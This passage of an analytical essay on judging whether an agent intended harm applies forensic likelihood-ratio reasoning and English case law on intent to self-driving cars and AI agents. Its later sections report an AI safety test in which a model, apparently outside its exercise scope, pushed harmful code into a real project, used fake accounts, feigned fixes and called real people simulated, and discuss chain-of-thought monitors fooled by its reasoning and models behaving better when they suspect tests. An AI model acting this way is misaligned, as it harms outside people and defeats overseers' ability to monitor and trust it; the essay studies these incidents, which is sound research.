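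A bigger problem is that the runs are not independent. All ten use the same software, and the policy in the pedestrian study always takes the same action in the same state, so rerunning an identical situation ten times would give the same result ten times. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, uses the term "double-counting" for treating connected observations as independent.

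The 0.05 for careful cars can mean two things. Perhaps every careful car fails one time in twenty, unpredictably, because of noise in its sensors. Or perhaps one careful car in twenty has a fault, such as a camera that never recognizes people in dark raincoats, and fails every time. After a single failure, this makes no difference to the calculation. After ten, it makes an enormous one. The next table keeps the overall failure rate of careful cars at 0.05 and changes only how many of them have a constant fault:

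| Careful cars with a constant fault | Attacker after ten failures | Reckless | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 22% | Practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 7% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 4% | 1% | 95% |

If one careful car in a hundred has a constant fault that stops it from seeing, the ten failures to brake that seemed to expose an attacker point instead to a faulty careful car. More identical runs would only strengthen the evidence for a fault, because the faulty car never brakes, while an attacker in this example brakes one time in ten.

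Repetition can therefore distinguish a habit from chance, but not malice from a constant error. The analyst might learn more from one run with the pedestrian in a bright coat than from ten more with the dark one. Likewise, ten real collisions by ten cars with the same software release may all come from one mistake in that release.

### The doctrine of chances

Courts have long reasoned from repetition. Under the doctrine of chances, the more often something unusual happens around a person, the harder it is to believe that each occurrence was an accident. The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore gave the example of a man hunting with a companion. If a bullet from the companion's gun flies past his head once, he may put it down to bad aim. If it happens again, and a third bullet hits him, he will conclude that his companion is shooting at him deliberately.

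The best-known application is the English trial of George Joseph Smith in 1915. His wife Bessie Mundy had drowned in her bath, and the court allowed the jury to hear that two other women had drowned in their baths after marrying him. He stood to gain money from each death. American courts use similar reasoning to admit a defendant's earlier acts as evidence of intent, though they generally exclude such acts when their only use is to show bad character.

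The reasoning works well when an innocent explanation needs a new coincidence each time. If Smith was innocent, three women had to drown in three unconnected accidents. But if a fleet of cars has a bad camera, that one fault can cause any number of crashes. A cluster of crashes by the same software is good evidence against bad luck, but the crashes after the first barely change the probability of a fault relative to that of a harmful goal.

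Even when the events are separate, clusters can mislead. In 2003, a court in The Hague sentenced the nurse Lucia de Berk to life in prison for murdering patients. Several deaths and resuscitations had happened during her shifts, and an expert testified that the probability of this by chance was 1 in 342 million. The expert had multiplied results from three wards, a method that makes almost any nurse look more suspicious the more wards she works on. Statisticians later used corrected data, allowed for ordinary differences between nurses, and got probabilities of roughly one in a few dozen.

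An appeal court confirmed the life sentence in 2004 and said it had not relied on the calculation. A Dutch court acquitted her in 2010, after new medical evidence suggested that patients had died naturally.

Even a correct figure would have addressed only one of the two explanations. Nurses who murder a series of patients are also extremely rare, and the court could not tell from the expert's number which explanation was more probable.

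### Reversing a conditional probability

A court could easily mistake "1 in 342 million" for the chance that de Berk was innocent. This error, called the *transposed conditional* or the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence.

In the three-driver example, a car that has failed to brake once still has a 47% chance of being careful, although a careful car fails to brake with probability 0.05. A lawyer might confuse the two figures and tell the jury that there is only a 5% chance the car was careful. The likelihood ratio can be misread in the same way. The failure is 18 times as probable from an attacker as from a careful car, but the car is still 50 times as likely to be careful as to be an attacker.

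*The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) compares this to confusing a medical test's sensitivity with its positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of sick people who test positive, and positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive test who are sick. When a disease is rare, most positive results can be false even if the test detects nearly every case.

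The Regulator suggests that when experts report how much more probable the observations are under one proposition than under another, they should warn that it "does not logically follow" that the first proposition is more likely to be true. How likely the proposition is also depends on the other evidence, which the expert may not have seen.

### Only harmful runs get investigated

A second problem in de Berk's case was that staff looked for suspicious events after they had begun to suspect her, and her presence could itself make an event seem suspicious. On the children's ward at the centre of the case, six patients died during her roughly three years there, compared with seven in an equally long period before she arrived.

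An investigator can make the same mistake with a car's history. Suppose the log contains 200 encounters with pedestrians, and the investigator picks out the ten in which the car failed to brake, because those led to complaints. Ten failures look like the bottom row of the repetition table, with the attacker at 78%. But a careful car that fails one time in twenty, at random, will fail about ten times in 200, while an attacker would have failed about 180 times. Once the investigator includes the 190 encounters in which the car braked, there is practically no case for an attacker.

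Selection also affects the prior. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the share of attackers among all cars on the road. Suppose every car that fails to brake hits someone, no other car does, and investigators open a file on each collision. Attackers are then about 1% of the cars in the files, and every file shows a failure to brake, whether or not the car was an attacker. An investigator who starts from 1% and then counts the failure to brake as new evidence gets 3%, which is three times too high, because the failure is the reason the file exists. An investigator can start from either 1 in 1,000 or 1%, as long as the failure counts only once.

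The counterfactual method has a related bias because it keeps only traces that end in a collision, but here the selection happens before the analyst is involved. The analyst can remedy this by asking for the car's complete record, including uneventful trips, and saying in the report how the case was chosen.

### What forensic standards require

Forensic scientists have dealt with these errors for decades, mostly in work on fingerprints, glass and DNA, and their rules suit software analysts fairly well. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* in 2015. The current international standard is ISO 21043-4 (2025), which covers interpretation, and a companion part covers reporting. The ISO series is voluntary for laboratories, according to *ISO 21043 Standards* from the US standards institute NIST.

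#### At least two propositions

ENFSI and ISO require the examiner to consider at least two competing propositions, typically one from each side. If there is no alternative, ENFSI tells the examiner to state that the value of the findings can't be assessed. The Regulator advises against reporting that findings are "consistent with" an allegation when nobody has offered an alternative, because the findings may be equally consistent with one.

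The propositions don't have to cover every possibility, and both may be false. A ratio of 18 for an attacker over a careful car doesn't show whether the evidence favours an attacker over a reckless car. ENFSI also warns against choosing a rival to make the ratio as large as possible. Someone who wants to show an attack would find it much harder to get a large ratio against "the car is reckless" than against "the car is careful". With three serious explanations, the analyst should report a ratio for each pair.

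If the manufacturer refuses to give an account of the crash, it seems sensible to follow the Regulator's advice for suspects who make no comment. The expert may propose an alternative explanation on the other side's behalf, but must say where it came from and offer to revisit the evaluation if the other side supplies its own.

#### Stated circumstances

Every likelihood ratio depends on background information. For the crash, this includes how wet the road was, where the truck stood and which version of the software was running. ENFSI asks for this information in the report, along with a caveat that the conclusions may need review if any of it changes. For example, if investigators learn that a mechanic had disconnected the front camera the day before, the probability that a careful car would fail to brake goes up, which lowers the ratio.

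Under the ISO standard, the examiner must also fix the propositions before the analysis, and must justify and record any later change. ENFSI also asks examiners to write down, before they look, the probabilities they expect for each possible finding, at least to the nearest power of ten. They should then try other plausible values to see how much the ratio changes. In the repetition example, this check would have revealed the drop from 78% to 3%.

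#### Reporting on the evidence

The examiner gives the probability of the findings under each proposition and leaves the probability of the propositions to the court. An analyst could likewise report only that a failure to brake is about 18 times as probable from an attacker as from a careful car. The court would then supply the prior odds, since it has heard the other relevant evidence, such as the manufacturer's emails and the owner's debts.

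ISO also says that an examiner "should not address questions concerning the intent of an accused person", and must not address guilt or innocence at all. This rule does not directly cover a car's intent, because a car is not an accused person, though its maker or owner might become one. The Regulator similarly leaves intent and recklessness to the court, but allows experts to address propositions that help the court decide.

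An analyst can follow both rules by wording the propositions in terms of the software. For example, one proposition could be that the policy favours actions that make hitting a pedestrian more likely, and another that it ignores pedestrians. Both describe how the car drives, and test results can make either more or less probable. The court can then decide whether to call the first "intention".

ISO 21043-5 (2025), which covers reporting, adds that examiners must not report more than the available information can support. That applies to the precision of their numbers too. The Regulator recommends giving only an order of magnitude when the data are limited, so a ratio of 18 would become "between ten and one hundred". An expert who relies on experience alone should give no number and warn the court that other experts may well disagree.

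### Putting the strength into words

Many laboratories translate the ratio into a standard phrase. The next table applies ENFSI's example scale and the Regulator's newer one to the three drivers. Its last column shows the attacker's actual probability, assuming repeated runs are independent.

| Evidence | Comparison | Ratio | ENFSI's scale | Regulator's scale | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
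| One failure | Attacker or reckless | 1.8 | Between no support and weak support | Does not assist | 1% |
| One failure | Attacker or careful | 18 | Moderate support | More probable | 1% |
| Ten failures | Attacker or reckless | 357 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable | 78% |
| Five failures | Attacker or careful | 1.9 million | Extremely strong support | Above the top of the scale | 16% |

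The bottom row is the most alarming. Five failures provide "extremely strong support" for an attacker over a careful car, yet the car is probably not an attacker. This is because there were 99 reckless cars for every attacker to begin with, and the failures are only about 19 times as probable from an attacker as from a reckless car. The phrase is correct for the comparison with a careful car, but a juror who takes it to mean that the car is probably an attacker will be badly misled.

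ENFSI notes that people may also misread "weak support" for one proposition as support for the other, even though the findings slightly favour the first. The Regulator's scale avoids some of this confusion by treating ratios up to about 3 as favouring neither proposition. That is probably wise for a single rough estimate, but ten independent ratios of 1.8 for the same proposition multiply to about 357.

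Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, point out that nobody can coherently combine such phrases with other evidence, since a court can't multiply "moderate" by "weak" as it can 18 by 2. They recommend never using a phrase alone, and would rather have the expert explain what the result does not mean and give examples of how it would change different starting probabilities. For the crash, an expert could show that a ratio of 18 turns odds of 1 to 900 into 1 to 50, and even odds into 18 to 1.

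### Claims of impossibility

ISO also allows a *categorical* opinion, in which the examiner states that a proposition is true or false instead of giving a likelihood ratio. The examiner may do this only if they judge that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. The denominator of the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then zero, which rules out the alternatives however low the prior odds in favour of the proposition were.

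Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, object that claims of impossibility let examiners bring back the certainty that likelihood ratios were supposed to replace. An examiner can consider and reject a few alternatives, but one who claims impossibility also dismisses all the alternatives that nobody examined. For example, a firearms expert who attributes a bullet to one gun excludes every other gun, including those the expert never tested. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that the court should decide whether to ignore such alternatives.

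The objection is even stronger when an analyst tries to infer a car's goal. The analyst might rule out chance, worn brakes and a broken camera, but never think of an outdated map or a hacker who had taken control of the steering. Ruling out an action can be much safer. In the dry-road example, the collision shows that the car did not brake. The Regulator accepts that an expert may sometimes rule out an activity in this way, but otherwise limits categorical opinions to questions such as where a material came from.

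## Testing whether the agent was mistaken

Cano Córdoba gives the example of a self-driving car that reads "30" on speed-limit signs as "80" and drives at 80 through a 30 zone. The car is trying to obey the limit, but to anyone watching it appears to intend to speed. Cano Córdoba replies that such a fault is functionally equivalent to an intention to speed for other road users, who are in the same danger either way.

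That is a good reason to take both kinds of car off the road equally fast, but not to blame their manufacturers equally. A manufacturer that rewarded its car for speeding chose the behaviour, while one whose camera confuses a 3 with an 8 may have been negligent, or may have done nothing wrong if somebody had painted over the sign.

The car that misreads signs needs its camera retrained, while the car built to speed needs a different reward, and neither repair would fix the other car.

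They are also equivalent only where the misreading happens. Suppose one car misreads 30 as 80 and otherwise obeys the limit, and another is built to drive at 80 everywhere:

| What the analyst changes | Car that misreads 30 as 80 | Car built to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the sign shows 30) | 80 | 80 |
| The sign shows 50 | 50 | 80 |
| The sign shows 30, and a radio signal that the car trusts more gives the correct limit | 30 | 80 |

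On the original street, both cars would get an intention quotient of 1 for exceeding the limit, because the environment model contains the true limit rather than the one the car read. The other two rows distinguish the cars by removing the suspected mistake. If a false belief caused the speeding, correcting it should stop the speeding, so a car that keeps speeding didn't need the false belief to do so.

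An investigator could treat the crash at the crosswalk the same way. They would restore the moment before the car accelerated, edit the scene so that the car's software registers a person stepping out from behind the truck, then let the car drive on in a simulator and check what the software reports. If the car registers the pedestrian and still accelerates, it has not simply overlooked them. But it may wrongly believe that it can get past in time, so the investigator would have to correct that belief too.

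### An agent that called real people simulated

Investigators recently ran this kind of test on a language model. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving hidden data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off some of the usual safeguards.

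When permitted methods failed, Mythos 5 turned to a real software project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted harmful code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as simulated.

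This was the worst of several cases. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs of different models, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

If Mythos 5 sincerely believed the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its conduct resembles the case of the misread speed sign. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted AISI's researchers as initially unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

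The deception in the record does not show whether the agent was mistaken, because an agent would also have to deceive a simulated maintainer to get the code accepted. The model's own excuses do not show this either. When a reviewer pointed out problems in the code, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them, and tried to add the harmful code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

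### Correcting the model's information before the act

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how AISI tested whether the model's stated belief explained its conduct. The method relies on how software handles long runs like this one, which produce more text than a model can work with at once. The software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the model continues from that.

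The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code. It described real people as simulated, so the investigators first made the wording neutral, for example by changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the model had found it through a coincidental keyword match, and that the attack would affect real people.

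They used each edited summary in two ways:

- They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access invented the responses to its commands, so it could not reach anyone.
- They separately asked the model direct questions, such as whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

For the first part, they ran 25 continuations for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, a total of 225 per model.

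Once the summary contained about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it attacked about as often regardless of the number of clarifications, and with all 16 it continued attacking in every sample. When the investigators also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 samples.

These are small samples. Even if the model's true rate of stopping with 16 clarifications were 11%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 25 runs. With the explicit instruction, the true rate of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The investigators also counted preparing an attack as continuing one, so "attacking" does not always mean the model carried out a harmful act.

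Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the misread sign. Correcting the information changed the model's answers but left its conduct much the same. The explicit instruction changed its conduct in 22 of 25 runs, so the model could evidently act on what the summary contained. One of the 16 clarifications had already stated that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, but this fact had much less effect than a prominent order with the same implication.

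The result is harder to interpret because the edited summary kept the model's ranked list of next steps, which included the attack. Mythos 5 may have continued partly because it was following its own notes. Another clarification stated that the attack would not help it reach the hidden data, so an agent coolly weighing the maintainer's interests against its task should also have stopped. Its persistence looks more like sticking to a plan than calculated indifference. Running the same test without the list would help show how much the list mattered.

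Answers and actions also diverged in models other than Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of them frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The exception, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, however, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

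### Clues that fit both explanations

The investigators also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file named CLAUDE.md, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. The model inferred from this file that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, but human developers who use such an assistant keep the same file.

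Suppose 40% of real projects like this one contain the file, and so do 40% of the fake projects an exercise designer would create. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the file is no evidence either way. A designer who wanted to plant a trap might include the file more often, but even if 80% of fake projects had one, finding it would raise odds of 1:100 that the project was fake to only 1:50.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid. Some of them fail for other reasons than the file does:

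- The project matched the theme of the exercise. Mythos 5 had found it by searching for that theme, so whatever it found was likely to match.
- The exercise had to be solvable, and this was the only way left. The argument assumes that attacking the project was part of the exercise, which is the point in question.
- Independent websites agreed on the dates. Consistency of this kind is more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, so this clue favours the opposite conclusion.

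Every invalid reason the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than any other model they tested. This one-sidedness is suspicious, but the test may exaggerate it. The maintainer was real, so bad arguments for that conclusion would have been easy to overlook. A fairer comparison would include some simulated targets, to see whether the model's errors still favored simulation.

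### Motivated reasoning or simple error

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion it needed to finish its task influenced how it read the evidence. The best case for a simpler error is that the model had come to expect simulations, just as a driver who has only driven on test tracks might assume that the people beside the road are dummies. That expectation would explain why its mistakes were all in the same direction.

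An expectation of simulations would not explain why the model continued after the investigators had given it enough information to answer that a real person would be harmed. It also fits badly with how the model's answers changed over time. For the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the investigators asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task.

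New evidence does not seem to account for this drift. Another model, Claude Opus 5, read the results of the commands in each run and judged how much more or less probable they were if the maintainer was part of the exercise. It found evidence against a connection in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

Lack of ability is an unlikely explanation too, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable models from the same company. When the investigators told models to look into whether the maintainer was real and report back, Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the others often concluded the opposite. It's hard to say what the right answer was in that experiment, since the evidence the models collected came from a simulator.

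The drift also allows a defence of the model. If Mythos 5 gradually persuaded itself again that it was in a simulation, it may have sincerely held that false belief when it acted, despite having answered correctly earlier. The model would deserve no credit for how it reached that belief, though. A driver who is late and so decides that the street must be empty is mistaken, but most people would still blame them for the mistake.

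Another possibility is that the model had no view about harm while it was attacking, because the task may not have prompted it to consider harm the way a direct question does. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm. By the standards that apply to people, failing to think about an obvious risk is closer to negligence, while considering the risk and explaining it away is closer to recklessness.

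None of these explanations requires that the model meant to harm the maintainer. It needed the maintainer to accept the code because it was trying to get into the network that way, but harm to the maintainer contributed nothing to the task. The evidence that Mythos 5 intended to deceive whoever was reviewing the code is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it intended to hurt a real person.

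### What stated reasoning can show

Most of this evidence comes from what the models wrote, either in their chains of thought or in answers to questions. A model may leave out the consideration that determined its action, or give a reason that had no effect on it. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify either source, but add that they could not have understood the incident at all without the chain of thought.

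Editing the summary is valuable because it does not rely entirely on what the model wrote about its reasons. The investigators changed the information in the summary and observed what the model did next. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, information that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. The direct questions are weaker evidence, because the model may not use the same information in the same way when nobody asks about it.

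OpenAI found that when its staff used one model for real tasks, 0.76% of the traffic contained claims that the situation was simulated, as Järviniemi and colleagues note. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it is in one. The statement is somewhat better evidence that the model believes it is, but a model inclined to rationalize would say the same thing.

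Another problem is that the reruns really were simulations. The tests could overstate the danger if a model noticed this and attacked more readily than it would on the real internet, or understate it if a model suspected a test of its conduct and behaved better than usual. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its commands were returning simulated results in only 9% of the reruns of the incident, so noticing the simulation is unlikely to explain its behaviour. The same problem was serious enough for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the investigators left that model out of their main comparison.

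They also relied on Opus 5 to classify all the models' responses and run the simulations, although it was one of the models under test. They know little about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and have only indirect evidence for their hypothesis that training rewarded reasoning that helped to complete tasks, whether or not it was sound.

### Anthropic's findings on similar incidents

Anthropic published its analysis of the AISI incident on the same day, 23 October 2026. It called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). That description assumes something about what the model believed, since nobody would call it dishonest to bluff a character in a game. AISI and Anthropic carried out separate analyses, but they shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than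 if they had worked independently. AISI was also giving the transcripts to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, but METR's review was still to come when the two reports appeared.

A month earlier, Anthropic had assessed four incidents of its own in which models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to attack because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had changed its mind and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of the model's statements alone.

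The investigators reran three of the incidents from chosen points and edited the evidence, much as AISI did. The three models responded very differently:

| Model | What it stated during the incident | What the reruns showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues indicated that nobody had authorized the attack |
| An internal research model | The internet was a complete replica, until it realized otherwise and stopped | It continued attacking in most reruns |
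| Claude Mythos 5 | The environment was a simulation | It stopped only when the evidence of the real internet was unambiguous |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to the car with the bad camera. It assumed that a real company was in scope because the company shared the fictional target's name. It was careless not to check, but it changed its conduct when the investigators corrected the assumption.

A single trace can mislead even when it favours the agent. The reruns suggest that the research model stopped attacking partly by luck, but anyone who read only the original trace would conclude that it had attacked by mistake and stopped as soon as it understood.

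Anthropic called the pattern in Mythos 5 "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which largely agrees with AISI's conclusion about the later incident. In a test that AISI did not run, Anthropic also showed each result from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the preceding task. The copies were much more likely to recognize that the results came from a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete, as one would expect if the task was biasing its reasoning.

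Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when the investigators told it that no outside observer would see its answer. An analyst who questions an agent after an incident should probably vary who the agent thinks will see its answers. Anthropic's tests of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it sometimes expressed more confidence than its internal state supported.

Biased reasoning can mislead automated monitors as well as people. Anthropic tested monitors that read chains of thought after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

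### Why newer models behave better

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could target someone outside the exercise. They also looked at the reasons the models gave in the runs where they held back:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for holding back |
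|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same clean score, but GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be too difficult, so it might well attack if the task were easier or it were more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

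AISI and Anthropic explain the improvement differently. Anthropic credits changes in training. It found that biased reasoning had generally decreased from one released model to the next, and that more training on good conduct reduced it in a test the training had not covered. In Anthropic's replication of the earlier Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

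Järviniemi and colleagues accept that training may have helped but think the newer models may also have realized what the test was for. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, its results are little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

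Both explanations could be true. Anthropic's experiment is the better evidence about causes, because Anthropic changed the training and measured the effect. But it measured biased reasoning, not attacks, and the same training might also make a model better at recognizing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues are working on more realistic simulations, which should help. If a newer model still refuses to attack when it has no reason to suspect a test, that would be good evidence that its conduct has improved.

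### Judging actions against decoded beliefs

If investigators knew what an agent believed, they could judge its actions by the world as it understood it. Consider again the car that accelerated to protect the pedestrian. These are the true collision probabilities from the three-state model and the ones the car believed, with an invented figure for coasting:

| Action | True probability of collision | Probability the car believed |
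|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Coast | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Accelerate | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Accelerating has an intention quotient of 1 under the true probabilities, which is the strongest possible evidence of intention. The same driving has a quotient of (0.1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.3 − 0.1), or 0, under the car's own probabilities. That is no evidence of intention, because the car chose the action that was safest by its own estimates.

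To do this for a neural network, researchers have to find its beliefs without relying on the text it produces. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to read them from the network's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square. The model had to move to the goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from having no internal walls to being full mazes. The main experiment recorded 3,000 runs.

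The first test measured only the model's behaviour, comparing each step with the best available one. The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

Experiments with a key showed the weakness of judging an agent's goals by its behaviour alone. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of journeys, and 75% of its wrong steps were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. An analyst who saw only these journeys might conclude that the key was one of the model's goals, but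 the model may have mistaken the key for something it needed or been drawn to a familiar kind of object.

The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, so an analyst can use it to check whether a wrong step came from a mistake about the goal's location. If the map has the goal in the wrong place and the model walks there, the model was mistaken. The step needs another explanation if the model walks elsewhere even though the map is right.

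The model's internal activity contained more information about the map and its longer plans before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next step afterwards. An investigator who measured this activity only when the model acted could miss information that had influenced the decision earlier.

This is much easier than working out what a self-driving car believed about a hidden pedestrian. The model could see the whole grid, and Arghal and colleagues chose that setting partly so that the model would not need to form beliefs about anything out of sight. They also had the true map to train the probes on. Crash investigators could train similar probes on recorded trips where they know whether someone was behind a truck, but the probes might be less reliable in the unusual conditions of the crash.

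A probe can also find information that the agent never uses. Part of the car's network might register a shape behind the truck without affecting the brakes. To check, investigators would have to alter that internal signal and see whether the car drives differently, as AISI altered the summary to see whether Mythos 5 would stop.

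## Reaching a judgement and wording the finding

Courts decide every day what people intended. They mostly rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts that let them infer something nobody observed directly. In a murder trial, these might include an earlier threat, a can of petrol in the defendant's car, or what the defendant did straight after the death.

Courts do not need certainty either. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove intention beyond reasonable doubt. In most civil cases, such as a claim for compensation, the claimant only has to show that an alleged fact is more likely to be true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence.

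The standard applies to each possible finding separately. In the example with three kinds of car, five failures to brake left a 16% probability that the car was an attacker, 84% that it was reckless, and under 0.01% that it was careful. A court could not find an attack even on the balance of probabilities. But it could be almost certain that the car was at least reckless, because the first two figures add up to more than 99.9%. (This assumes that the failures are independent and that no careful car has a constant fault.)

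### A driver and a police officer

One of the best-known English cases on intention, the House of Lords' *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960), also involves a car. Jim Smith was driving through Woolwich, London, with stolen scaffolding clips in the back when a police officer who knew him, Leslie Meehan, told him to pull over. Smith accelerated instead, with Meehan clinging to the car. After about 130 yards, Meehan fell under an oncoming car and died.

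The evidence of Smith's intention was circumstantial and partly contradictory. Witnesses put his speed between 20 and 60 miles per hour, and several saw the car zigzag. Three oncoming cars had hit something, which must have been Meehan because Smith's car had no marks on it. Smith said that he had panicked, that he hadn't realized Meehan was still holding on, and that the heavy load had made the car sway. According to another officer, he also said "I only wanted to shake him off", which he denied.

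The trial judge told the jury to convict Smith of murder if a reasonable man in his place would have realized that serious injury was likely. An appeal court reduced the conviction to manslaughter, ruling that the jury should have considered what Smith himself realized during those few seconds. The House of Lords restored the murder conviction. It held that once the jury was satisfied that a sane man had deliberately done something unlawful to someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated".

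Under that rule, it would be enough to show what a reasonable driver would have expected to happen, so an analyst would hardly need to know what a car believed.

Parliament rejected the rule seven years later. Under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a court or jury does not have to infer that someone intended or foresaw a result merely because it was a "natural and probable consequence" of their actions. A jury may still infer intention from the consequences, but it must consider all the evidence and draw whatever inferences seem proper.

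### Virtual certainty

Section 8 did not settle how much a person must foresee before a jury may find that they intended it. In the House of Lords case *R v Woollin* (1998), Lord Steyn reviewed the confusion that followed. In one earlier case he discussed, a woman had burned down the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but on different tests. One required her to have foreseen that death or serious injury was highly probable, another that it was probable, and the third that there was a serious risk of it.

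In *R v Nedrick* (1986), the Court of Appeal set a much stricter test in a similar case. Ransford Nedrick had a grudge against a woman, poured paraffin through her letterbox and set it alight. Her 12-year-old son died. Nedrick told the police that he had only wanted "to wake her up and frighten her". The trial judge had allowed the jury to convict him of murder if he knew that serious injury was highly probable. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong and substituted a conviction for manslaughter.

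The court suggested a direction for the rare cases in which the defendant may have been aiming at something other than harm. Under it, the jury may infer an intention to kill or seriously injure only if it is sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what the defendant did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant realized this.

This means a person can intend a result without wanting it. The court borrowed the example of a man who, to escape someone chasing him, boards a plane he knows is going to Manchester. He intends to travel to Manchester even if it is the last place he wants to be.

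In *Woollin*, a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to hurt the baby, but the trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if he had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter because this phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. It kept the *Nedrick* direction but changed "infer" to "find".

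The prosecution had also defended the Court of Appeal's view that the virtual-certainty test applies only when the defendant's actions and their consequences are the only evidence of intention. The House of Lords rejected this limit, partly because it would make the meaning of intention depend on which evidence was available. An investigator should likewise use the same definition of intention for a manufacturer that kept its logs and one that deleted them.

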